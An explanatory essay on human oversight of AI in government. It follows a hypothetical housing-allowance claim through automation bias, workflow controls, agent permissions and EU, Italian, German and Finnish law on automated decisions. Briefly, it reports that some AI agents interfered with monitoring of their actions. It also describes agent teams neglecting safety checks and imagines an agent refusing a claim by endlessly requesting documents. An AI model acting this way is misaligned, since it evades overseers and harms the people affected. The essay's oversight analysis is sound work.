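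Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review by the same researchers that AI agents update automatically, covers generative AI. By October 2026, it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes include a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

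These averages combine widely varying results from students, doctors and paid online workers doing very different tasks. They do not give the error rate of a caseworker who reviews a language model's refusals. Experiments also need an agreed right answer, while some administrative decisions depend on what would be fair. In many of these tasks, the person and the machine worked from the same material. An agency whose reviewers can find new information, as Joan's appeals officer did, has more reason to expect a benefit than one whose reviewers only reread the model's summary.

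### What happens in working agencies

The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that officials reject, is the easiest figure to obtain outside experiments. Polish job centres once used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Prison staff in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. By one count, they disagreed with it in about 3% of cases.

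Such low override rates could mean that officials are careless or that nearly all the recommendations are right. Suppose three agencies each make 10,000 decisions and override the recommendation in 100 of them, a rate of 1%.

| | Wrong drafts | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
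| Agency C | 400 | 4 | 96 | 492 |

Reviewers in Agency A catch every error. In Agency B they miss nine out of ten, and in Agency C they do no better than if they overturned drafts at random. These agencies cannot be told apart by their override rates. But a rate close to zero does limit how many errors reviewers can be catching. If a system is known to be wrong in 4% of cases, clerks who override 1% must be missing at least three-quarters of its errors.

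A technical fault in Allegheny County made a better test possible. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse, and the fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the scores it should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

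The screeners did not know about the fault, so other information must have raised their doubts. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them the epistemic access that Joan's official lacked. This is strong evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real cases, but it comes from a single office and from staff who had made such decisions before the tool existed. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, their successors might do less well.

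Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which American judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. No one learns whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate how good the overrides were. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

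The judges overrode often and mostly badly, so a high override rate is no better a sign of effective review than a low one. The average also hides the successful 10%. If a court could identify these judges, it might do well to give them more freedom to override and the others less, but it would then have to explain to defendants why their judge's powers depended on a statistical record.

### Green's criticism of oversight requirements

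In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green draws on such evidence to argue more broadly that people mostly cannot identify and correct an algorithm's errors. They defer to automated systems in some cases and, in others, depart from good advice for bad reasons. Their discretion can even add new inconsistency and racial bias to decisions. Yet the 41 policy documents Green examined assume that people can correct these errors, and many of them either restrict fully automated decisions or insist on room for human discretion.

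On this view, an oversight requirement can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency that faces objections to its risk model can answer that a human always has the final say. If that human catches few errors, the answer disposes of the objection and leaves the fault in place. (It may also shift the blame for the fault onto the reviewer.)

In the earlier example, suppose officials who handled all 10,000 cases without the machine would make 300 errors. The machine makes 400, and review brings that down to 376. Review is worth having once the machine is in use, but the agency would have done better never to adopt the machine. The promise of human oversight may have persuaded a legislature to allow the purchase.

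Green therefore argues that agencies should produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The EDPS agrees that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, but it attributes much of the failure to poor implementation and lack of control over the system. If that is right, better review could answer at least part of Green's objection, and there is some evidence on how agencies might improve review.

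Training can help if it lets reviewers practise on a system's actual mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered errors in training became better at spotting them, but they report that such benefits have been inconsistent. Practice alone may not help much. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people used an algorithm for several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

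Explanations have a mixed record more generally. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found that explanations combining text and images made retired police officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 one found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that may also have differed in other ways.

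Giving reviewers more *time* has somewhat better support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased people's reliance on automated advice. An official with four and a half minutes per draft faces both. But reviewers may not use extra minutes unless they have a reason to look closely. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. Sterz and colleagues more cautiously list accountability as something that can help or harm a reviewer's intentions. For example, an official who expects to be punished only for overriding the system will learn to approve its drafts.

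An *independent first judgement* means that the official decides before seeing the machine's answer, and then compares the two. Joan's official would have opened the file without the words "undeclared income" on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias, and adds that people's early experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. This supports the method only indirectly. The Dutch police experiment suggests a drawback, because officers trusted advice that agreed with them. An official whose first judgement is prejudiced may treat the machine's agreement as confirmation and dismiss its disagreement. The method also loses most of the time the machine was supposed to save, so an agency might use it only for a sample of claims or for the most serious decisions.

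*Selective review* would concentrate officials' time on the claims where they are most likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, limiting the person's choice to this set made the joint decisions more accurate.

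The meta-analyses give some further support for dividing the work. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. In the much larger 2026 collection, some division of labour was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better of people or AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

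Suppose Joan's agency could identify 1,000 doubtful claims among the 10,000, and that these contained 250 of the 400 errors. With ten times as long for each claim, officials might correct 60% of those errors, or 150, and wrongly overturn 2% of the 750 correct decisions, or 15. That would leave 265 errors, compared with 376 when they reviewed all 10,000 claims quickly.

The figures hold only if the agency can tell which claims are doubtful. A model may assign its highest confidence to cases where it lacks a crucial fact. A program that did not account for back pay might have classed Joan's refusal as certain and sent it without review. Officials would also need to fully check a random sample of the "certain" claims to estimate how many people in her position the selection misses.

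## Supervising whole workflows, including those run by AI agents

An official who checks one draft at a time may never learn that the matching program has made the same mistake in two hundred other files. A supervisor who compares the files can spot the mistake and have the program changed. This supervision matters more when an agency uses AI agents, which may take dozens of steps between one human decision and the next.

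### Controls above the single case

The table shows how an agency like Joan Pruitt's might control a whole workflow, and how late each control takes effect.

| Control | Who acts | On what information | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A manager and a system administrator | What the task requires, and what damage each action could do | Before any claim arrives |
| Routing of exceptions | The system diverts the claim, and an official decides it | A rule or confidence score that marks the claim as unusual | Before the decision |
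| Sampled audit | An auditor who can open the full files | A random sample of finished claims | Weeks after the decision |
| Performance alarm | A supervisor | A running figure, such as the share of refusals overturned on appeal | Hours to months, depending on the figure |
| Reversal | An appeals officer, or a manager for a whole batch | A known error and a list of the claims it affected | After claimants have felt the effects |
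| Suspension | A senior manager | Signs of a serious fault, perhaps before anyone knows the cause | After the first harm |
| Redesign | Managers and developers, sometimes the legislature | A diagnosis of the cause | Often months |

Permissions and exception routing can prevent a wrong decision only if someone has foreseen the problem. Nothing in the March tax record would have distinguished Joan's back pay from concealed income.

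Audits can find problems that nobody foresaw, if the sample is large enough. If a share *p* of refusals contains an error, a random sample of *n* refusals will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of refusals contain the back-pay error, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance with a sample of 300 falls to 26%. The auditor also has to open the payslips to recognise the error. An auditor who sees only the summary that the approving official saw could check every refusal and still miss it.

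An alarm covers all the claims but relies on an indirect sign of trouble. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a quarter of the people wrongly refused appeal and win. The agency then sees 10 successful appeals, or 1% of refusals, although the true error rate is 4%. An alarm set at 2% would not go off. It would also be slow, because if claimants have six weeks to object and an appeal takes two months, the figures for March are not complete until July. A sudden jump in the number of refusals would show up within a day, but it might have a harmless cause.

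An agency can reverse a decision in its records more easily than it can undo the effects on a claimant's life. If it back-pays Joan's allowance, she gets her money, but she may already have had to leave her flat. If it reverses a wrongful payment, the claimant may owe money already spent on rent.

A manager can suspend a system before anyone understands what is wrong with it. But unless officials are ready to settle claims by hand, suspending the system also stops allowance payments. Redesigning the system can remove the cause of an error, but the error may affect every claim decided before the redesign is finished.

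### Keeping the organisation in the loop

These controls belong to different people. The auditor cannot change the matching rule, and the developer who can change it may never hear about appeals. Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argue that people and AI can work together reliably only if the organisation as a whole stays involved, and not just the individual who uses the system. They distinguish four loops, which would look something like this at Joan's agency:

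- *AI use*: an official reads a draft and corrects it.
- *AI customisation*: staff use such corrections to change the risk threshold or retrain the model.
- *The original task*: staff check whether the people entitled to an allowance receive one, which is the purpose of the work.
- *Contextual change*: managers notice that a new law or a new pattern of employment has made the old design unsuitable.

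An official who approves drafts takes part in the first loop. The other loops need meetings, budgets and someone whose job includes acting on what the official reports. If the official corrects the same back-pay error every week and nobody changes the rule, the organisation is not learning from the official's corrections.

Herrmann and Pfeiffer support the argument with two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when equipment will need repair. An organisation gets better feedback in this setting than a benefits office does, because an unexpected breakdown shows that the forecast was wrong, while a person wrongly refused an allowance may give up. In a later workshop paper, Herrmann (2025) applies the idea to oversight. He sets out seven principles of exchange between the parties involved and argues that technical measures cannot provide oversight unless organisational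 practices keep that exchange going.

### Where feedback fails between levels

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more detailed account of how such exchanges break down. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. She describes a hierarchy in which each level constrains the level below and receives feedback about the effects. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a *process model*, a representation of the current state of what it controls. When this model is wrong, even a competent controller can take an action that would have been right in a different situation.

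One of Leveson's cases is the contamination of the public water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, which killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The province had stopped testing municipal water in its own laboratories, and it did not require private laboratories to report bad results to the environment ministry or the health authority. The laboratory testing Walkerton's water told the town's water utility about the contamination, but the utility's manager concealed it from health officials. Those officials had the power to act, but they did not warn residents to boil their water until four days later because they did not know it was contaminated.

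A benefits agency has similar levels, and feedback can disappear between any two of them.

| From | To | What should be reported | How the report can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The team supervisor | Which records it checked for each claim | The summary omits that it checked one month |
| The appeals office | The developers | Why appeals succeeded | The office counts successful appeals but does not record the reasons |
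| The agency | The ministry | How many refusals were wrong | The quarterly report covers only speed and cost |
| The ministry | The legislature | How the income limit affects people with irregular earnings | The evidence arrives after the legislature has renewed the law |

In Joan's case, the appeals officer corrected one decision. Unless the developers learned the reason for the correction, they would still have a process model in which the matching rule worked.

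Many governments have not built these channels for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 member countries for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). It found that 11 audit AI systems after deployment, 8 have mechanisms for citizens' feedback or complaints about AI, and 10 measure any effect of their AI projects, although 30 have an institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. The survey leaves out Germany and the United States. It covers 2023 and 2024, so some countries may have added these channels since. Ordinary appeals may partly make up for missing channels, though an appeals office may not know which of its cases involved AI.

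### One claim in the hands of an agent

Suppose Joan's agency replaces its chain of programs with one AI agent that can use the agency's records and outgoing mail. A manager tells the agent to settle every housing claim within ten days.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish an AI system's autonomy from its "agency", meaning what it can perceive and affect. "Reach" is a clearer word for agency in a discussion of public agencies. At level 1 of reach, the system can only reason about material it has received. At level 2 it can use safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

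| Step | What the agent does | Level of reach | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Joan's form and payslips | 1 | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Queries the tax record for March and finds the gap of 900 euros | 3 | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Selects what to do next: check other months, ask Joan or her employer, or treat the gap as concealed income | 1 | Someone has to notice the choice first |
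| 4 | On some claims, writes to the employer | 5 | Nobody can; the employer now knows about the claim |
| 5 | Saves a pending decision | 4 | An official deletes it |
| 6 | Sends the decision and closes the file | 5 | Joan has to appeal |

The third step matters most for Joan, but it produces nothing for anyone to approve. If the agent goes straight from the gap to a refusal, the draft at step 5 may look exactly like the one the official signed before. If the agent writes to the school first, it may do harm before the draft exists. An official who approves the final letter therefore supervises only the end of the process. The agent may also take different steps for the next claimant, so the agency cannot list in advance every intermediate result that needs a signature.

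Requiring a person to approve each action would restore control over the steps, but it would remove the operational autonomy that makes the agent useful. The most important human decisions therefore come earlier, when someone sets the agent's goal and permissions. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division of work, in which a person sets the goal and boundaries but does not direct each step.

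Safin and Balta describe six design tactics, most of which Joan's agency could use to set those boundaries:

- *Tool provisioning* determines which tools the agent has, for example whether it can use the outgoing mail.
- *Tool fencing* limits how it can use a tool. The mail system could reject any refusal based on an income gap unless Joan had received a question about the gap and 14 days to answer.
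- *Write staging* keeps an action provisional. A refusal could remain pending until someone confirms it.
- *Checkpoints* stop the work at a fixed point for human review, however confident the agent is.
- *Escalation* passes a case to a person when the agent detects that it may be out of its depth.

The sixth, delegation to other agents, increases autonomy by replacing a person's part in the work.

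Fencing makes the tool block the forbidden action, so it does not depend on the agent following its instructions. In this example, the manager who adopts the 14-day rule protects every claimant with an unexplained gap, including those whose files no official will open. The manager therefore has more influence over refusals than the official who signs forty drafts a day.

But the fence can only enforce conditions that software can check. It can confirm that Joan had time to reply, but not that the agent understood her reply or that it would be fair to count her back pay. If the law gives officials discretion over irregular earnings, the agency needs a rule that sends such claims to an official. Otherwise the agent's goal and the model's training will determine the result, perhaps without anyone having considered whether the earnings should count.

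### Separating autonomy, reach and accountability

Levels of automation and phrases such as "human in the loop" describe mainly how much a person takes part. Safin and Balta's two axes show why this is not enough. A system that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries has high autonomy, but it can do little damage if it can only read. A system that changes official records has wide reach, even if a person triggers each change.

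Safin and Balta argue that the two axes constrain each other. The more autonomy a system has, the fewer errors people can correct along the way, so the designer has to limit its reach to what it can do reliably. A task that needs wide reach requires more human involvement.

One of their worked examples is a public organisation that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. At first, experts could review every classification before the system sent the email. As the classifier improved, the designers removed this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. They did not use write staging, because the recipient could report a misdirected message. This makes sense if the main risk is delay, but less sense if the document contains medical details, because the wrong recipient may already have read them. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on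 which of its consequences the designer considers.

Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, separates three dimensions: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability configuration. Each is a continuum, with thresholds where the form of oversight has to change. Engin argues that fixed categories such as "human in the loop" miss gradual shifts. For example, an official may still formally make the decision while relying increasingly on analysis that nobody in the office can check.

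Two agencies whose AI agents have identical permissions and checkpoints may still differ in whether anyone has to answer for the refusals. The third dimension captures this difference, which Safin and Balta's axes leave out. Safin and Balta's scheme is more helpful to a designer deciding whether the agent should be able to send letters. The frameworks are compatible, so an agency could use both.

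Both are proposals. Safin and Balta describe their curves relating autonomy to agency as qualitative and leave empirical validation to future work. Engin calls the lack of long-term validation HAIG's most significant limitation and says its dimensions still need robust measures.

A basic test would be whether independent assessors rate the same system at the same levels. Researchers could then test Safin and Balta's main claim by varying an agent's autonomy and reach separately on simulated benefit claims with known answers. If the claim is right, widening the agent's reach should increase uncorrected harm more when autonomy is high than when people check its work. Testing HAIG would require a longer study, in which researchers use its thresholds to predict when an agency's oversight will run into difficulty. Its extra complexity would be justified if those predictions were better than ones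 based only on whether a human was in the loop.

### Is the human reviewer a fallacy?

One position holds that the idea of a human reviewer is a fallacy once agents work continuously. Suppose an agent handles 500 claims a day and takes 30 actions on each. Reviewing all 15,000 actions for half a minute each would take 125 hours, which would occupy about sixteen officials full time. Many actions would take effect before anyone reviewed them. The reviewers would also depend on the agent's own record of its actions, and they could rarely learn enough in half a minute to oversee it effectively.

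Evidence from government supports part of this position. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner combined a literature review with interviews with civil servants in AI-related roles. Agencies tend to approve systems at set points and leave compliance to separate units, whereas AI agents operate continuously and across departments. The study concluded that agents make existing oversight problems worse and that agencies need to build supervision into daily operations. The interviews show what people close to the work expect, but they cannot show how often oversight of agents fails, since few governments had much experience with agents at the time.

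People can control a system without reading everything it does. For example, an agent that can only save refusals as pending cannot refuse anyone, however many steps it takes. If officials can find and undo its other actions, they also keep the power to correct it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a similar approach in its framework for companies. According to PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies*, the framework calls for clear limits on agents' autonomy, rules on when a person must approve an action, and monitoring throughout a system's life.

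This reply is convincing for harms that an agency can describe in advance, but weaker for harmful combinations of permitted actions. Suppose an agent may request documents and may close a file when a claimant does not respond. It could in effect refuse Joan's claim by asking for one more document each time she replies, without using the power to refuse. Limiting the agent's power to refuse claims would not prevent this, but an audit of closed files might reveal it.

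Reversing an error also depends on someone discovering it in time. Developers have reported that some AI agents interfered with the monitoring of their actions, so an agency should keep its logs and stop controls where agents cannot tamper with them.

The first position is therefore right that nobody can meaningfully approve every step, but people can keep some control by deciding what kinds of action an agent may take and which claims require a person's judgement. They lose the chance to consider the merits of each remaining claim before it is settled. An agency could measure how well the other controls compensate for this by planting known faults in a test copy of the workflow. It would count how many faults led to a wrong letter and time how long staff took to find and reverse the rest.

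### When several agents share the work

An agency may divide the work on a claim among several AI agents, with one matching records, another scoring risks and a third drafting letters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two deliberately conflicting goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge cost 500, so catching the 27 cases needed to meet the first goal would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient on average. The researchers measured how safety and cost traded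 off under each arrangement.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, who worked on separate parts of the program. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For the next two models the gap was about 35 points, and for the two least capable it was 5 points or less. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An agency therefore could not use tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, to predict how a team would behave.

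Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover harmful results or to try to fix them. Statistically accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap. This adjustment alone cannot prove the cause, and the explanation fitted the recommender task less well. The pattern still resembles the division of labour in the conventional longwall mines.

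Adding peer reviewers did not close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety failures across the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, helped more, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams close to the single-agent results on most models in both software tasks. In separate consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit for the model with the clearest gap.

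All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and none handled benefit claims. The target was also the behaviour of a single agent, which may itself make the wrong trade-off. The results give an agency a reason to have one agent check the whole claim, with the power to stop it, instead of adding reviewers to each part.

The safety lead in these experiments was itself an AI agent, so an agency would still need to name a person to answer for the results. The World Economic Forum (2026) likewise demands that companies name an executive to answer for the consequences of an agent's actions.

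### What organisations do so far

Most organisations seem cautious about what they let agents do alone. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (2026) draws on conversations with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including public bodies, companies and universities. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They used agents mainly for structured tasks whose results they could check and whose errors were limited or reversible, and many required human approval at set points. These are the organisations' own accounts, and the sample is too small to show what is typical.

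More organisations report identifying risks from AI agents than report assessing the whole system around them. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) covers 31 organisations that submitted reports under an international code of conduct for advanced AI, 26 of which build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways to identify risks from agents, but only eight described assessments that also covered the agent's tools, the data and memory it could access, the systems it connected to and the work it supported. Others may do this without reporting it. An assessment of the model alone would not show whether an agent can only save a refusal or can also send it.

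The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious public programme. In April 2026 its cabinet announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister describes "autonomous execution and decision-making" and series of actions carried out without human intervention.

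The first agents had more modest roles. The Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes four, launched in May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer-service agent finds information for staff. In August, a news agency report on a workshop for more than 100 federal officials, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), quoted Huda Al Hashimi, one of the programme's leaders, as saying "Human leads, AI enables". The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that 17 partners had joined the government's AI programme by late November.

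The 50% target does not determine how much authority will move to machines. A service might count towards it because an agent decides claims, or because an agent helps an official find the right form. These two uses would require very different permissions and supervision.

The programme's incentives may also affect how carefully departments make that choice. Ministers and directors general will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. The April announcement promises continuous assessment of performance and impact, but it sets no limit on wrongful decisions and no deadline for correcting them. In Leveson's terms, the cabinet will have regular feedback on speed. Unless departments also report errors and successful appeals, it might not learn that a service that moved to agents on time was refusing people like Joan.

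## Whom the law makes the decision-maker

A manager can give an AI agent permission to send a refusal letter. The law determines whether the letter binds Joan Pruitt and whose decision it is. Some legislatures require a person to make the decision. Others allow automation under conditions, or allow it more freely and give the claimant rights to contest the result. An agency can formally comply with any of these rules without anyone examining what the machine produced.

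### Reserving the decision for a person: Italy

Article 14 of Italy's general statute on AI, Law 132 of 2025, reserves administrative decisions for people and lets public bodies use AI only to support their decision-making. When the law was still a bill, the Senato della Repubblica explained that under this rule the person keeps the power to decide and is the only one responsible for decisions and procedures that involve AI. The text of the law, the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), always leaves medical decisions to doctors (Article 7) and the interpretation of the law, the weighing of evidence and rulings to judges (Article 15).

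If an Italian agency refused Joan the allowance, it could not tell her that the system had decided, because an official would have had the legal power to grant it. But Article 14 does not specify what that official must read before signing, and under Article 3 the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the European Union's AI Act. A court that wanted to require the official to review the case more fully would probably have to base that duty on another source of law.

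It is also unclear how strictly to read "only". *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a summary of the enacted law by the Sondrio bar association, describes the officials' responsibility as residual. On a strict reading, the official with forty drafts would be solely responsible for a matching rule that a contractor wrote and the official had never seen.

Article 14 may not cover Joan's matching program, although that program caused the error. Law 132 takes its definition of AI from the AI Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had already dealt with such a program in 2019, when it heard complaints from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to distant schools. It held that the process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or contradicting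 the automated result.

### Automating only where the law leaves no choice: Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a machine to issue an administrative decision with no human involvement if a legal provision authorises it and the law leaves the agency neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether a vague legal term applies). A program could therefore apply the income limit of 1,500 euros but could not decide whether counting Joan's back pay would be unfair.

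The legislature thus keeps control over where automation happens, and no program chooses between lawful outcomes. But section 35a restricts only the choice of outcome, and the error behind Joan's refusal came earlier, when the agency established the facts. A program that compared 2,080 euros with 1,500 would have exercised no discretion. Section 24 of the same act partly covers this risk by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that the person has stated, even if the automated procedure would not have found them. This would help Joan if she had mentioned the back pay, but she would have needed to know that it mattered and to find somewhere on the form to write it.

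German social benefits, including the housing allowance, come under a separate code with a looser test. Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, and does not mention discretion. It repeats the duty to consider facts the claimant has stated. Somebody has to write the rule for which claims call for individual handling, and that rule may determine which claimants ever reach an official.

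An agency can also avoid section 35a by adding an official's signature, because the section covers only fully automated decisions. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, argues that an official who signs an AI draft without reviewing its substance complies only formally with section 39, which requires an authority to give its main reasons. The letter states reasons, but no person based the decision on them. The federal government has been running autonomous administrative agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026, and Huck points out that neither section was designed for them.

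Huck goes further and argues that an administrative decision can bind people only if a human takes responsibility for it. This is difficult to reconcile with German tax law, under which a fully automated assessment binds the taxpayer even though no official has looked at it. Huck's position could still hold if the people who chose to automate can take responsibility for the decision, but then it would not require a human to consider the individual case.

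### Making someone answerable for the automation: Finland

Finland's rules take that approach. Since May 2023 its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to settle a case without a person checking and approving the result. The authority must first assess which matters need individual consideration. It may then automate a case that raises none of these matters, or one in which an official has already considered them. For instance, an official could decide whether to disregard Joan's back pay, and a program could then calculate the allowance and send the decision.

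The program must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, so a model that has derived its own rule from past cases may not make the decision. France's Constitutional Council set a similar limit in 2018, holding that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

Finnish law also makes the authority responsible for preparing for mistakes. Companion rules on information management require it to document and test the processing rules, monitor the results, and adopt a formal decision before it starts automating. That decision identifies who is responsible, which matters because Finnish officials are personally liable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had objected that earlier bills on automation left this liability unclear. The authority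 must tell people when a decision about them was automated, and they can generally ask it to reconsider the decision free of charge.

Under these rules, Joan's lawyer could find the single-month check in a document and identify the officials who had approved its use. The rules go further than Italy's Article 14 because they extend to the people who designed the process. But the authority itself makes the prior assessment. If nobody there thought of late wages, it would classify claims like Joan's as needing no individual consideration, and the program would refuse her even if everyone followed the procedure correctly.

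### Giving the affected person rights: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies usually need the last exception. The safeguards must include at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

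Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official's approval is enough to make a decision partly human, an agency can avoid the article by employing someone to approve whatever the system produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited one form of this avoidance in December 2023.

The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general description. It argued that it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court examined the three conditions in Article 22.

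| Condition | The Court's answer | Joan's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad enough to include the calculation of a score | The model's calculation could qualify too |
| It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling | SCHUFA's software worked out the probability of repayment from personal data | The model works out its score the same way |
| It has a legal or similarly significant effect | A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases | This depends on what officials do with scores above 60 |

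The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A bank employee may still sign the refusal, but the Court placed the decision earlier, when the score was produced and the outcome was mostly settled.

The Court's second reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have nobody against whom to exercise the right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

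A court would have to extend the judgment to cover Joan, whose score never left the agency and did not concern a contract. The argument about missing explanations is weaker in her case, since one agency holds both the score and the file. The argument about reliance applies more easily. If officials refused nearly every claim that scored above 60, Joan could argue that the model had decided and the official had only passed the decision on. It would not be enough for the agency to reply that the scores were accurate, because the test is how far people rely on a score, not whether they are right to. But the Court did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score, and it relied on the German court's finding about how banks behaved. A claimant would need similar evidence about officials, most of which the agency holds.

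### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the Court considered what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. After an automated credit assessment, a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing ten euros a month, and CK wanted to know why.

The Court held that a person in CK's position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could understand either. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must disclose it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

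A useful explanation for Joan might be a single sentence, such as "If your March record had shown 1,500 euros or less, we would have granted the allowance." She would have seen at once that the back pay was the problem. Even with a right to an explanation, though, she has to find the error herself, after the refusal has arrived. An explanation can also describe the rule accurately without revealing that the rule is a bad one, for example if the agency never mentioned that it had checked only one month.

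### When a human counts as involved

European data protection authorities agreed in guidance from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, look at the available input data and take additional factors into account. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view.

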